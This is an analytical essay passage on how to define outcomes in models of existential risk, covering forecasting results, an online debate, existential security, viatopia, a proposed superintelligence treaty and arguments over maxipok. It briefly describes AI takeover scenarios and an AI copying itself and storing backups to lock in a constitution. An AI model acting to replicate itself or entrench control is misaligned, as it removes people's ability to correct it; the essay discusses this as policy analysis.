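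By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall. Both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had assigned a 9.3% probability to the result that language models achieved on MATH, a test of mathematical problem-solving, while specialists had assigned it 21.4%. This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' views on how soon powerful AI will arrive. It is much weaker evidence about whether such AI would kill people, which is a separate part of the forecast.

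In June 2025 the institute began a standing panel of experts, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The panel's first three waves covered general AI progress, scientific discovery, and the adoption and social impact of AI. These outcomes are nearer than extinction, so forecasters can learn sooner whether they were right.

Even these surveys' results can be reported as answers to a different question. The panel's members estimated what share of their fellow panellists would say, in 2030, that the world most closely resembled a "rapid progress" scenario. The average answer was 23%, which the report at first presented as the probability of that scenario. But an expert could be certain that 23% of the panel would pick the scenario and also certain that it would not happen. The institute corrected the wording in November 2025 after readers objected, according to a comment under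 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

### The forum vote of March 2025

In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with limited resources, held a week-long debate comparing two outcomes. Users rated how strongly they agreed or disagreed that extra effort does more good by lowering the chance of "our extinction" than by "increasing the value of futures where we survive". The second option excluded anything that worked by preventing extinction.

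A footnote defined "our" as all intelligent life that originates on Earth, which can include AI. Under this definition, if an AI killed every human and then built its own civilisation, that would not count as extinction. The philosopher William MacAskill pointed out in a post for *Existential Choices Debate Week* that most AI safety work therefore belonged on the "value" side. Someone whose top priority was stopping AI from killing humanity should have voted against prioritising extinction.

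In Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), William Kiely wrote that the footnote completely changed the meaning of the claim, ignored it and voted to agree fairly strongly. Owen Cotton-Barratt disagreed with the claim because he thought AI mostly endangers the value of futures in which some intelligence survives. Two voters could want to fund the same safety project and still vote on opposite sides of the scale. Others based their votes on tractability, or how much difference extra work can make. One thought that improving the future was probably more important but also much harder.

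Toby Tremlett, who ran the debate, considered changing the footnote so that a world left to AI systems without moral value would count as extinct. Cotton-Barratt objected that people would then disagree about what counts as extinction whenever they disagreed about what has moral value.

The same confusion affected the probabilities. In Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a written discussion held during the week, Fin Moorhouse put the chance of extinction this century far below 1%, partly because he would count surviving AI systems as survivors. MacAskill guessed 1% to 5% for passing a point of no return. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on advanced AI, estimated about 90% without one, and thought that the AI systems left behind probably wouldn't count as life that matters morally. The estimates differ partly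 because the participants disagreed about who counts as a survivor, as well as about what AI will do.

The organisers' closing post, *Best of*, presents the final vote as an image, with no total or average in the text. An average would mean little anyway, because voters were answering different questions. The voters were self-selected users of one website, whose users have unusual views about the future, and they could read each other's arguments and change their votes during the week. The result therefore can't show what AI researchers or the public think.

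Self-selection can strongly affect survey answers on this subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard University event a version of the first AI Impacts extinction question. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. Slightly different wording and more than two years of AI progress probably account for part of the difference.

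## A stable safe state as the outcome

Humanity could survive to 2100 and still not be safe. Several writers have therefore described the goal as reaching a certain condition rather than avoiding a disaster by some date. Three such conditions are existential security, the end of the acute risk period, and viatopia. They have a good deal in common, but a world could meet one without meeting another.

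### Existential security and the arithmetic of survival

Toby Ord, whose definition of existential catastrophe Carlsmith uses, set out the idea of existential security in *The Precipice* (2020). The forum post *what is existential security*, which quotes the book at length, gives Ord's definition as "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". To get there, humanity has to preserve its potential by surviving the dangers of the next few decades, and protect it by building lasting safeguards. Once the world is secure, Ord proposes a "long reflection" on what kind of future is worth having before people try to bring it about.

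Even a small risk per century adds up to a large total risk if it never falls. The chance of surviving many centuries is the product of the chances of surviving each one. A constant risk of 0.1% per century leaves about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 centuries (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), whereas a risk that starts at 10% and halves each century leaves about an 81% chance of surviving forever (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …).

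| Risk per century | Chance of surviving 1 century | 10 centuries | 100 centuries | 1,000 centuries | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, constant | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0% |
| 1%, constant | 99% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% | 0% |
| 10%, halving each century | 90% | 81.3% | 81.3% | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| 1%, falling by a tenth each century | 99% | 93.7% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

The bottom row is Ord's own example. A model that stops after one century would rank the constant 0.1% best and the halving risk worst. The halving risk gives a better chance of survival than the constant 0.1% only after about 207 centuries, so someone who cares only about the next 20,000 years should still prefer the constant risk. A modeler who chooses a stable safe state as the outcome must still decide how much the distant future matters.

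Ord describes the total risk as a budget that people have to spread over the whole future. In Gan's models, a cumulative hazard of *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*), so keeping the total risk below 10% means *H* can never exceed about 0.105. A single century at 1% risk uses almost a tenth of that. The 75% risk for a full-speed takeoff, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also uses, corresponds to an *H* of 1.386, about 13 times the whole budget.

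The risk doesn't have to reach zero, and Ord thinks aiming for zero could backfire. It doesn't have to keep falling for ever either. As the forum post points out, a steady risk of one in 100 trillion a year adds up to only about 1% over a trillion years, by which time some physical limit may have ended civilisation anyway.

Ord gives two reasons why the risk might keep falling without ever greater effort. Work such as building institutions to manage risk reduces it in many later centuries as well as this one, and dangerous new technologies may eventually run out. Both reasons are plausible but uncertain. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) summarises a prominent claim that humanity is living through a "time of perils", a once-in-history period in which civilisation will either secure stability or perish. If that claim is wrong and the danger never subsides, every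 policy has zero chance of reaching a stable safe state, and a modeller would need another outcome to compare policies.

### The end of the acute risk period

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, has used a narrower goal, which is to end the acute risk period. Rob Bensinger of MIRI uses this phrase for the time in which someone who works out how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, could destroy the world soon afterwards. The period ends when nobody can do that any more.

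In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) reached this goal by working backwards from a good long-run future for all sentient beings. MIRI thought that people knew very little about what such a future would look like, and that rushing to lock in one conception of it would probably lead to catastrophic mistakes. It concluded that people need a stable period to learn more, and that they first need to end the acute risk period, because irreversible decisions made under severe time pressure would probably go very badly. This is a means-ends network like those Keeney draws, built by repeatedly asking how an objective could be achieved.

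Further down the network, MIRI expected AGI itself to provide the means of reaching a stable safe state. A careful project would build a system with only the abilities needed for a few engineering tasks, which would produce a technology that ended the danger. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains that this path would surprise MIRI least if things went well, and that MIRI was not trying to build AGI. In November 2025 MIRI's governance team proposed an almost completely different means to much the same end when it published a draft treaty that would ban the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

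LessWrong's short wiki entry *Acute Risk Period* defines the phrase more broadly, to include nuclear war. On this definition, the period lasts until people have spread so far across the stars that no single act could destroy everyone. A treaty that reliably stopped dangerous AI would end the acute risk period in Bensinger's sense but not in LessWrong's.

### Viatopia

*What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026) proposes a more demanding goal, viatopia. This is an intermediate state in which society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. The long reflection is one form viatopia could take. MacAskill doesn't require viatopia to last long, because superintelligent systems might help people do a lot of thinking in a short time.

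A footnote to the essay defines a viatopia precisely as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed "best feasible outcome". That outcome is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as judged from today by a very intelligent and well-informed observer.

A society can meet this definition despite a high risk of extinction. Suppose the best feasible outcome has a value of 100 and extinction has a value of 0. A society with a 1% risk of extinction and an average future worth 40 if it survives has an expected value of 39.6, so it does not qualify. A society with a 40% risk of extinction and an average future worth 90 if it survives has an expected value of 54, so it does. MacAskill presumably would not welcome a 40% risk, and he offers an alternative definition for people who don't think value can be measured this way: a very high chance of a near-best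 outcome and a very low chance of an astronomically bad one. The riskier society would not meet that definition.

To use the 50% rule, a modeller would first have to estimate the value of the whole future, which an intermediate goal was supposed to make unnecessary. In practice, people would judge a society by the example conditions listed in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the same essay on the website of MacAskill's research group. These include material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war, very low catastrophic risk, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn the arrangement. Decision analysts would call these conditions proxies for the 50% rule.

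| | Existential security | End of the acute risk period (Bensinger) | Viatopia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Total existential risk over all time is low | Nobody can destroy the world with AGI | Expected value is at least half that of a best feasible outcome |
| Dangers covered | All existential risks | AGI | All existential risks, and mediocre futures |
| How long it must last | As long as humanity could | Until people can make good decisions about the long run | Possibly a short time |
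| Permanent tyranny | Doesn't qualify | Could qualify | Almost certainly doesn't qualify |

### What a model would have to measure

A model of catastrophe only has to estimate the level of risk up to its end date, but a model of safety also has to estimate the level of risk at that date, whether that risk is rising or falling, and how easily something could undo the safe state.

The level of risk is hard to observe directly. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% a century, and a century passes without a catastrophe. The chance of that was 99.9% if the risk was 0.1% and 90% if it was 10%, so their confidence in the lower figure should rise from 50% to only about 53%. Modellers therefore have to estimate the level from the factors that determine it, such as how many groups could build a dangerous system and how often inspectors would catch one.

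The trend depends on how much of the danger is state hazard, from systems already in use, and how much is step hazard, from advances to stronger ones. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* points out that slower progress spreads the same advances over more months, which adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. If the advances carry a total step hazard of 0.2 and the state hazard is 0.01 a month (both invented), the chance of catastrophe is about 32% over 18 months and 43% over 36. Going slower is safer only if people use the extra time to reduce the hazards.

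How easily a safe state can be undone can matter more than the risk while it lasts. Suppose a treaty holds existential risk at 0.001% a century, but has a 5% chance of collapsing in any century, and each collapse brings a 20% chance of catastrophe before the treaty can be restored. The possibility of collapse then adds a risk of 1% a century (5% × 20%), which is 1,000 times the risk under the treaty.

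A description of the world at one moment can't show whether a safe state is stable. Sienicki and Sienicki describe the world by whether humans survive, what civilisation can do, and how much meaningful control people have, and they warn that such a description cannot by itself establish irreversibility. They are writing about catastrophes, but the same is true of safety. Two peaceful, well-governed worlds might look identical in 2100 even though one depends on a single ageing leader.

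### Why aim for an intermediate state

The best argument for this outcome is that it distinguishes a lasting safeguard from a temporary one. If the risk were 20% a century forever, humanity would survive another four centuries on average. Halving the risk in this century only would raise the average to 4.5 centuries, while halving it in every century would raise the average to nine. A model that ended in 2100 would give both policies the same score.

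People can also observe a safe state, or at least some parts of it, long before they can observe the value of the whole future. By 2045 it should be possible to check whether governments track the chips used to train AI, whether inspectors have caught anyone cheating, and what happened next. Keeney and McDaniels scored climate policies on the position in year 20 for a similar reason.

An intermediate goal also keeps options open. MacAskill compares humanity to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows that a good education will help, and to lost travellers who head for higher ground. The list of conditions for viatopia is based on the same idea. It adapts the philosopher John Rawls's concept of primary goods, which are things that rational people want whatever else they want. Very low catastrophic risk is probably the least controversial condition on the list, while followers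 of some religious and environmental traditions would dispute that a good society needs material abundance.

MacAskill contrasts this approach with "protopianism", fixing the most urgent problems one at a time without any larger picture. The transition to superintelligence may bring many huge problems at once. MacAskill doubts that protopianism can settle whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to become wiser and more secure. A commenter, Simon, replied that protopians would plausibly work on the same primary goods, and asked for cases where the two approaches would lead to different actions. How fast to develop AI is one such case if faster progress would cure diseases but leave less time to build lasting safeguards.

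### When safety is tyranny

A world government that watched everyone and controlled every large computer might keep the risk of extinction close to zero for thousands of years. It would not provide existential security under Ord's definition, because an unrecoverable dystopia is itself an existential catastrophe. To apply this definition, a modeller has to work out which governments are unrecoverable. A model that covers only extinction or AGI would count the tyranny as a success.

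Some people who worry about existential risk think a concentration of power is worth accepting, because a world with only a few powerful actors might be more likely to survive than one where many groups could each build a misaligned superintelligence or a terrible biological weapon. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin 2026), MacAskill responds that this is "not an insane view" but that concentrating power would probably put a near-best future out of reach. Any single ruler probably has mistaken moral views, the route to absolute power tends to select bad people, and a ruler without equals hears little criticism. This argument seems right to anyone who wants a near-best future but is less persuasive to someone who wants only survival, so the disagreement is partly about which outcome variable to use.

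A model could count a world as safe only if its people can still remove whoever is in charge. It should then report the probability of stable tyranny separately, because policies that lower the probability of extinction may raise the probability of tyranny.

### Worlds that survive without becoming stable

Humanity has survived with nuclear weapons since 1945, although no arrangement makes nuclear war impossible. It might also survive with AI for a long time while catastrophe remains possible. A model whose outcome is "a stable safe state by 2100" would score that future at zero, the same as extinction.

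This can distort a choice between policies, as two invented ones show.

| By 2100 | Catastrophe | Stable safe state | Still exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold policy | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Cautious policy | 5% | 30% | 65% |

The cautious policy is more likely to avoid catastrophe by 2100, but the bold policy is more likely to reach safety by then. A fairer score would credit each exposed world with its chance of becoming safe later. If an exposed world has a chance *s* of reaching safety in each century and *r* of catastrophe, its chance of eventually reaching safety is *s* ÷ (*s* + *r*). With *s* at 15% and *r* at 5%, this chance is 75%. The bold policy then scores 50% + 0.75 × 40%, or 80%, and the cautious policy scores about 79%. The cautious policy would score higher if exposed worlds had more than an 80% chance of eventually becoming safe.

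The deadline is therefore much less of a problem once the model includes what could happen to the exposed worlds afterwards. But the modeller then has to estimate *s* and *r* for a century that has not happened yet.

### Vague conditions

In a comment on MacAskill's essay, David Mathers asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. He also noticed that the essay did not mention concentrations of power or wealth. In the later interview, how widely power is distributed is one of the key questions about viatopia. The omission supports Mathers's doubt because it resembles how Bond and Keeney's students forgot their own most important objectives.

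Wei Dai, another commenter, focused on the condition that better arguments should win out over time. People disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and Wei Dai thinks most people lack the mental capacity and philosophical tradition to reflect on their values well. On this view, meeting the condition requires a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that is convincing enough for everyone to accept.

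This is a serious problem for viatopia, and MacAskill describes the list of conditions as provisional. It matters less for existential security, because people can define a low risk without agreeing on what makes an argument good. EA Forum's *Existential security* defines the term as "a stable state of negligible existential risk". A modeller can make this precise enough for a model by replacing "negligible" with a number and "stable" with a length of time. Any such definition still depends on which surviving civilisations count as existential catastrophes, and people disagree about that.

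### Stability against openness to change

A state that is hard to undo is also hard to correct. In a 2026 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill agreed that making an open, experimental process permanent is in tension with preventing any particular result from becoming permanent. MacAskill's answer is "lock-out", or locking in a deliberately open-ended process such as the US Constitution, which is hard to change but lets people debate, vote and pass new laws. But such a process can also lock in particular results. The original Constitution stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808 and prohibited amending that clause until then.

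Another of MacAskill's examples is a rule against settling other star systems before 2100, because whoever leaves first might keep a permanent advantage. In LessWrong's version of the acute risk period, the period ends only once people have spread across the stars, so the rule might prolong it. Someone mainly worried about lock-in would support the rule even though it might be opposed by someone mainly worried about a disaster on Earth.

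Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, object to the whole approach. They argue that viatopia and the long reflection sound liberal in the abstract but risk illiberalism once someone tries to implement them. They would rely instead on markets and democracy, which correct errors without anyone having to know the end state in advance. Marx saw real problems in early industrial society and predicted a crisis, but in their account liberal institutions produced solutions nobody could have foreseen, including the welfare state.

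Goldstein and Salib's argument is a good reason to judge a safe state by its institutions as well as its level of risk, but a weaker reason to drop the safe state as a goal. Industrial societies could make mistakes and recover, which isn't possible after extinction. They also accept that liberal institutions may need radical changes, for example because an AI that can vote could multiply its votes by copying itself. In the discussion of MacAskill's essay, Ord answered a similar argument for markets by pointing out that an efficient outcome can be wonderful for one person and miserable for eight billion. Goldstein and Salib would use taxes and transfers to prevent that, so their proposal depends on governments remaining willing and able to redistribute.

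### Policies that score well

Policies do well on this outcome if they last, if people can verify that others are complying, and if someone can fix them when they go wrong. MIRI's draft treaty is meant to meet all three conditions. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the treaty's main purpose is to reduce the risk of human extinction from superintelligence "stably and verifiably".

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a treaty that the United States and China would sign first. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Owners of more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move them to monitored facilities, and members could call for inspections at short notice. The ban is meant to last only until AI development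 can continue safely.

A fixed limit on computation would protect people less each year, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. If, for illustration, the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, then after ten years the limit would permit systems that would take about 1,000 times the limit to train today. MIRI's proposal therefore includes restrictions on some research and a technical body that can update the thresholds.

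The draft treaty also has to balance stability against the ability to correct mistakes. Members would hold a review conference every three years and could amend the treaty by consensus. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, during which the others could make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. Easier withdrawal would make the treaty less stable, but a ban on withdrawal would trap members if the treaty turned out to be a mistake. As a last resort, the draft allows cyberattacks and military strikes on facilities that are developing superintelligence. A model limited to AI risk would include the benefit of preventing a disaster but leave out the chance that the strikes start a war between nuclear powers.

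A pause that is easy to break may score worse than no pause at all. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill argued that halting new training runs now would let less careful developers catch up while everyone kept stockpiling chips. If anyone then broke the pause, progress could be faster than before. He would prefer to slow down when AI begins to automate AI research, and to start tracking chips well before then. MIRI's draft treaty would also control chips and their supply, so this criticism applies less to it than to a simple ban on training.

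Spreading responsibility can also make a safe state harder to undo. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* recommends reaching safety through many acts by many people and institutions, instead of one decisive act. This takes more coordination but less extreme risk-taking. MacAskill similarly would rather have a coalition of democracies build superintelligence than the United States alone, but he isn't sure that either is better than leaving it to regulated companies. If each of five members had an independent 30% chance (an invented figure) of becoming authoritarian, the chance of all five doing so would be about 0.2%. The true chance would be higher, because the same technology would put pressure on all five governments at once.

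## The value of the long-run future as the outcome

Under Nick Bostrom's maxipok rule, altruists should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Making a surviving world better does not count towards this goal.

Bostrom offers maxipok as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impartial concern. It builds on his 2003 argument that a civilisation spread through space could contain an astronomical number of lives, so even a slightly better chance of getting there would outweigh almost any other benefit. He concluded that utilitarians who add up everyone's wellbeing should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". This gives them a good reason to care about the long-run future, but not yet a reason to work only on preventing catastrophes, because other changes might last just as long.

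That conclusion depends on how good the possible futures are. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that existential risk is most useful as a concept when likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones. If every future scores either below 5 or above 95 on a scale from 0 to 100, moving from the lower group to the upper one adds at least 90 points, while no improvement within a group adds more than 5. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then nearly all that matters. If futures are spread evenly between 0 and 100, a future that avoids catastrophe might still score only 40, and raising it to 60 would be worth a great deal.

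In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) call this two-peaked assumption Dichotomy and argue against it. In their strict version, no action can remove the two peaks or move the world into the gap between them.

### Surviving times flourishing

A simple model shows what is at stake if the assumption is false. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, treats the expected value of the future as a product:

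expected value ≈ *S* × *F*

*S*, for surviving, is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century. *F*, for flourishing, is the value of the future if we avoid one, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. A supplement written with the economist Philip Trammell derives the model by assuming that futures after a catastrophe are worth nothing and that today's policies don't affect the chance of surviving later centuries. That chance therefore multiplies the value of every option equally and drops out of the comparison.

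MacAskill's illustrative figures are 80% for *S* and 10% for *F*, which give an expected value of 8% of the best feasible future. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise *S* to 100% and the expected value to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every future that avoids catastrophe as good as the best feasible one would raise *F* to 100% and the expected value to 80%, a gain of 72 points. With these figures, raising *F* to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe.

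The first four rows below use figures from *Better Futures*, and the last two use invented ones.

| *S* | *F* | Gain from solving survival | Gain from solving flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5 points | 32.5 points | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2 | 72 | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25 | 90.25 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01 | 98.01 | 9,801 |
| 80% | 90% | 18 | 8 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 50% | 45 | 5 | 0.11 |

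Someone should put survival first if they think that almost any free and peaceful future would be close to ideal (the fifth row), or if they expect AI to cause a catastrophe unless something changes (the sixth row).

MacAskill and the philosopher Fin Moorhouse think *F* is low because the value of the future may depend on several factors, such as how people treat digital beings, what they believe makes a life go well, and how they divide up space. If society's success on each of five such factors is independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and the future's value is the product of the five, then the average future is worth (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, of the maximum. A society could do well on four factors and still lose most of the value by doing badly on the fifth. Multiplying the factors is a guess about how value works, and if they added up instead, the average would be 50%.

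Trammell gives another argument for working on flourishing, which is that the worlds that most need saving may have less valuable futures. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and an *F* of 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and an *F* of 1%. If someone prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that they are in the badly run world (0.38 ÷ 0.40), so the future they save has an average *F* of only 1.9%. Preventing every catastrophe would add 0.38 points to the total in this example, compared with 2 points if risk and quality were unrelated.

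The correlation could also go the other way. If clever algorithms can get far more out of a given computer, AI may become dangerous sooner, but the same computers could support a much better future. MacAskill and Trammell think the point about badly run worlds is stronger but call the matter debatable.

### Splitting a policy's effect in two

Solving a whole problem isn't an option that anyone has. To compare actual policies, MacAskill and Assadi divide the change in expected value into two parts:

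change in expected value = (*Px* − *Pb*) × *Kb* + *Px* × (*Kx* − *Kb*)

- *x* is the action under consideration, and *b* is the baseline, in which the decision-maker simply wastes the time or money
- *Px* and *Pb* are the probabilities of no existential catastrophe, given the action and given the baseline
- *Kx* and *Kb* are the expected values of the future if no catastrophe happens, again given each

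The part before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, the value it adds by changing the chance of catastrophe. The part after it is the trajectory impact, the value the action adds by changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens. The formula comes from subtracting the old expected value, *Pb* × *Kb*, from the new one, *Px* × *Kx*, and adding and subtracting *Px* × *Kb*. It measures value relative to what follows a catastrophe, so it has no term for making the aftermath less bad.

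The split between survival and trajectory is partly a matter of convention. If an action raises *P* from 50% to 80% and *K* from 10 to 20, the formula gives 3 points for survival and 8 for trajectory. An equally valid version values the extra survival at the new *K* instead of the old one and gives 6 and 5. The total is 11 either way, so it is the figure to use for ranking options.

In MacAskill and Assadi's main example, advanced biological weapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1% to 0%. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every future time. If a future without the government is worth 100, then:

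- existential impact = (1 − 0.99) × 100 = +1
- trajectory impact = 1 × (95 − 100) = −5

The world government lowers the expected value from 99 to 95, yet it is the better choice under maxipok because it reduces existential risk. At a starting risk of 5%, the two options would have equal expected value, and above that the government's would be higher.

This is a sound counterexample to maxipok as a strict rule, but it depends on comparing a risk that lasts one century with a permanent loss. If the terrorist threat would otherwise continue at 1% a century and the government would end it permanently, the chance of survival without the government would fall below 95% after about five centuries, making the government the better choice. Real governments would have to guess how long both the danger and the loss of freedom would last.

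### Three reasons to expect two peaks

Even if the example works, maxipok could still be right about nearly all real choices if futures cluster at two extremes. One reason they might is that civilisations could converge. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would approach the best possible path over time. On this view, a society good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve perhaps 90%.

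MacAskill and Assadi reply by imagining an immortal dictator who controls the world. The dictator might discover what is morally right and not care, or might avoid moral arguments so as never to be persuaded by them. Such a future could have almost any value, depending on what the dictator wanted.

A more careful argument for convergence comes from economics. People may have preferences of the form *U* = *f*(*x*) + *g*(*y*), where *x* is spending on oneself and *y* is spending on moral goals. Each extra unit of *x* adds less satisfaction than the one before, because a person can enjoy only so many houses, but extra units of *y* don't lose value in this way. A person with astronomical wealth would then spend nearly all of it on moral goals, even if they cared about morality only slightly.

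But some selfish desires also have no natural limit, such as wanting to live as long as possible or to collect star systems. And people who spend a fortune on moral goals may have the wrong goals. MacAskill and Assadi imagine them building "endless temples to their favoured god". The argument makes it likely that very rich societies would spend heavily on something other than comfort, but it doesn't show that they would spend the money well.

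Value might also have a ceiling low enough for most surviving civilisations to get close to it. The value of an outcome would then be *f*(total wellbeing), where *f* always rises but never passes an upper limit. If *f* is tanh, for example, a society with a total wellbeing of 3 in some unit has 0.995 of the maximum value, and making it ten times larger adds only half a percent. This fits common sense quite well. Few people would give up a guaranteed future in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better.

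The ceiling would support maxipok only if it fell within a narrow range. If it were too high, many surviving civilisations would fall well short of it, and if it were too low, the world would already be near it, so extinction would lose little. A ceiling on total value also makes what we should do today depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens have fared, because the value of their lives counts towards it.

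Bad futures are a bigger problem for this argument. It seems plausible that a hell with ten times as many victims is about ten times as bad, in which case badness has no limit to match the ceiling on goodness. MacAskill and Assadi put the number of reachable star systems at roughly 10²². If one happy solar system is close to the ceiling, a universe full of suffering would be more than 10²² times as bad as the best future is good. Even a tiny chance of that would make survival bad in expectation, so the two-peaked argument would count against preventing extinction.

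The remaining argument is that a few uses of resources may be vastly better than all others. MacAskill and Assadi call the best one "valorium", a placeholder for whatever produces the most value from a given amount of matter and energy. If ordinary good uses produce less than a thousandth as much value, a civilisation that doesn't produce valorium is worth almost nothing compared with one that does.

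Some evidence from human experience suggests that the best experiences are much better than others. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. On the other hand, people's perceptions of light, sound and weight rise much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and there is some sign that pleasure works the same way. Most people also wouldn't give up ten years as good as their best moments for a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, which suggests they don't think the best possible experience is a thousand times better than their best moments.

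MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right because all this evidence comes from human brains, which did not evolve to reach the greatest possible happiness. They also warn that even though nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless, it doesn't follow that nearly all likely ones are. For example, General Motors makes working cars even though almost no possible arrangement of metal is a working car.

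### Futures in between

Even if valorium exists, different groups may divide up the future's resources. If people who want to produce valorium control 30% of the resources and everyone else produces almost nothing of value, the future is worth about 30% of the maximum. Raising the first group's share to 31% adds one percentage point of the maximum if civilisation survives, while cutting existential risk by one percentage point adds only 0.3 points in expectation. The share could in principle be anything from 0 to 100%, so the future's value could be anywhere from almost nothing to the maximum.

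This is MacAskill and Assadi's best argument against the two-peaked assumption, but it is stronger for a few large groups than for many small ones. If thousands of groups with varied aims settled space, the average across them might be hard to predict and harder to change, and reaching the point where space is divided would matter most.

Someone who gives half their confidence to a two-peaked distribution and half to an evenly spread one should also put substantial probability on the middle. The exception is if the stakes are much higher when the two-peaked view is true, because that view would then dominate the average. MacAskill and Assadi reply that the same reasoning would give even more weight to increasingly extreme views, with no natural place to stop.

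### Effects that might wash out

Another defence of maxipok is that only catastrophes have lasting effects. Empires fall, constitutions change, and the influence of any reform may fade to nothing over a million years. MacAskill and Assadi call this view persistence scepticism. They point out that it wouldn't support maxipok, because the effects of a dictatorship that leaves survivors would fade too. It would support a narrower rule, to maximise the chance that *some* civilisation descended from humanity survives. A civilisation of AI systems that had killed everyone would satisfy this rule, so the rule gives little reason to work on AI alignment. Such a civilisation would also have satisfied the definition in the 2025 forum vote.

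They also think the view is false, and that lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. They describe two ways lock-in could happen. First, an AI system told to enforce a constitution could copy itself, store backups in many places and compare itself with the original to check that its goals had not drifted, which no human institution has been able to do. Second, if people settle other star systems, the distances may make each one much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever arrives first could keep it indefinitely.

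A temporary event can lead to lock-in. A dictator who holds power for 10 years might use that time to secure another 20, and use those 20 years to reach advanced AI and make the regime permanent.

This makes lasting effects plausible, but their direction also has to be predictable. Preventing extinction meets this condition more easily than most reforms do. A delegate who helps write the charter of a world body may well influence the next million years without being able to tell whether that influence will be good. An AI that faithfully enforces a constitution may also have to interpret the text in circumstances nobody foresaw, and its interpretation could shift even if its goals don't.

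### What extra effort can change

MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against giving priority to flourishing. With *S* at 80% and *F* at 10%, raising *S* by one percentage point is worth as much as raising *F* by an eighth of a point. That increase in *F* seems small, but the comparison is of little use unless someone can identify a project that would raise *F* by at least that much.

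There are several reasons for doubt. A single company or charity can pay for alignment research or stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but settling AI rights or the ownership of space requires laws, and often treaties. People alive today may oppose a reform that leaves them worse off. Some of the problems will arise only once AI systems are far more capable than today's researchers. Those systems can then work on the problems, so early work may be irrelevant. And if superintelligence arrives within a few years, a new field may not have time to achieve anything.

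MacAskill and Trammell admit they were wrong to see AI safety as hopelessly speculative in its early days. They expect that foundational research and new organisations could make work on flourishing more tractable in the same way.

The neglect of these problems strengthens the case for working on them. The US government values preventing one death at around $10 million. On that basis, Americans should be willing to pay more than $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point cut in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill them all. They spend far less than that, but governments can draw on this willingness to pay as the dangers become clearer. Few people have a comparable desire to see distant galaxies put to good use.

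MacAskill and Trammell roughly guess that flourishing has about 100 times the scale of survival, is 10 to 100 times more neglected, and is 10 to 100 times less tractable. They say the last two roughly cancel out, which would leave flourishing about 100 times more important to work on. But they conclude only that it is at least "in the same ballpark" as survival. Their caution is justified because all three numbers are guesses.

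### Where catastrophe ends and a poor future begins

Cotton-Barratt, who also took part in the forum debate, objects that maxipok is a heuristic and so can't be false. He argues that a heuristic should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with the alternatives, which one clever counterexample doesn't settle. He also thinks MacAskill and Assadi haven't shown that people who pursued their suggestions would do better than people who followed maxipok. The challenge is fair, because a government, or two rival governments, can organise around "reduce existential risk", while "improve the long-run future" invites a dispute about whose idea of improvement to use.

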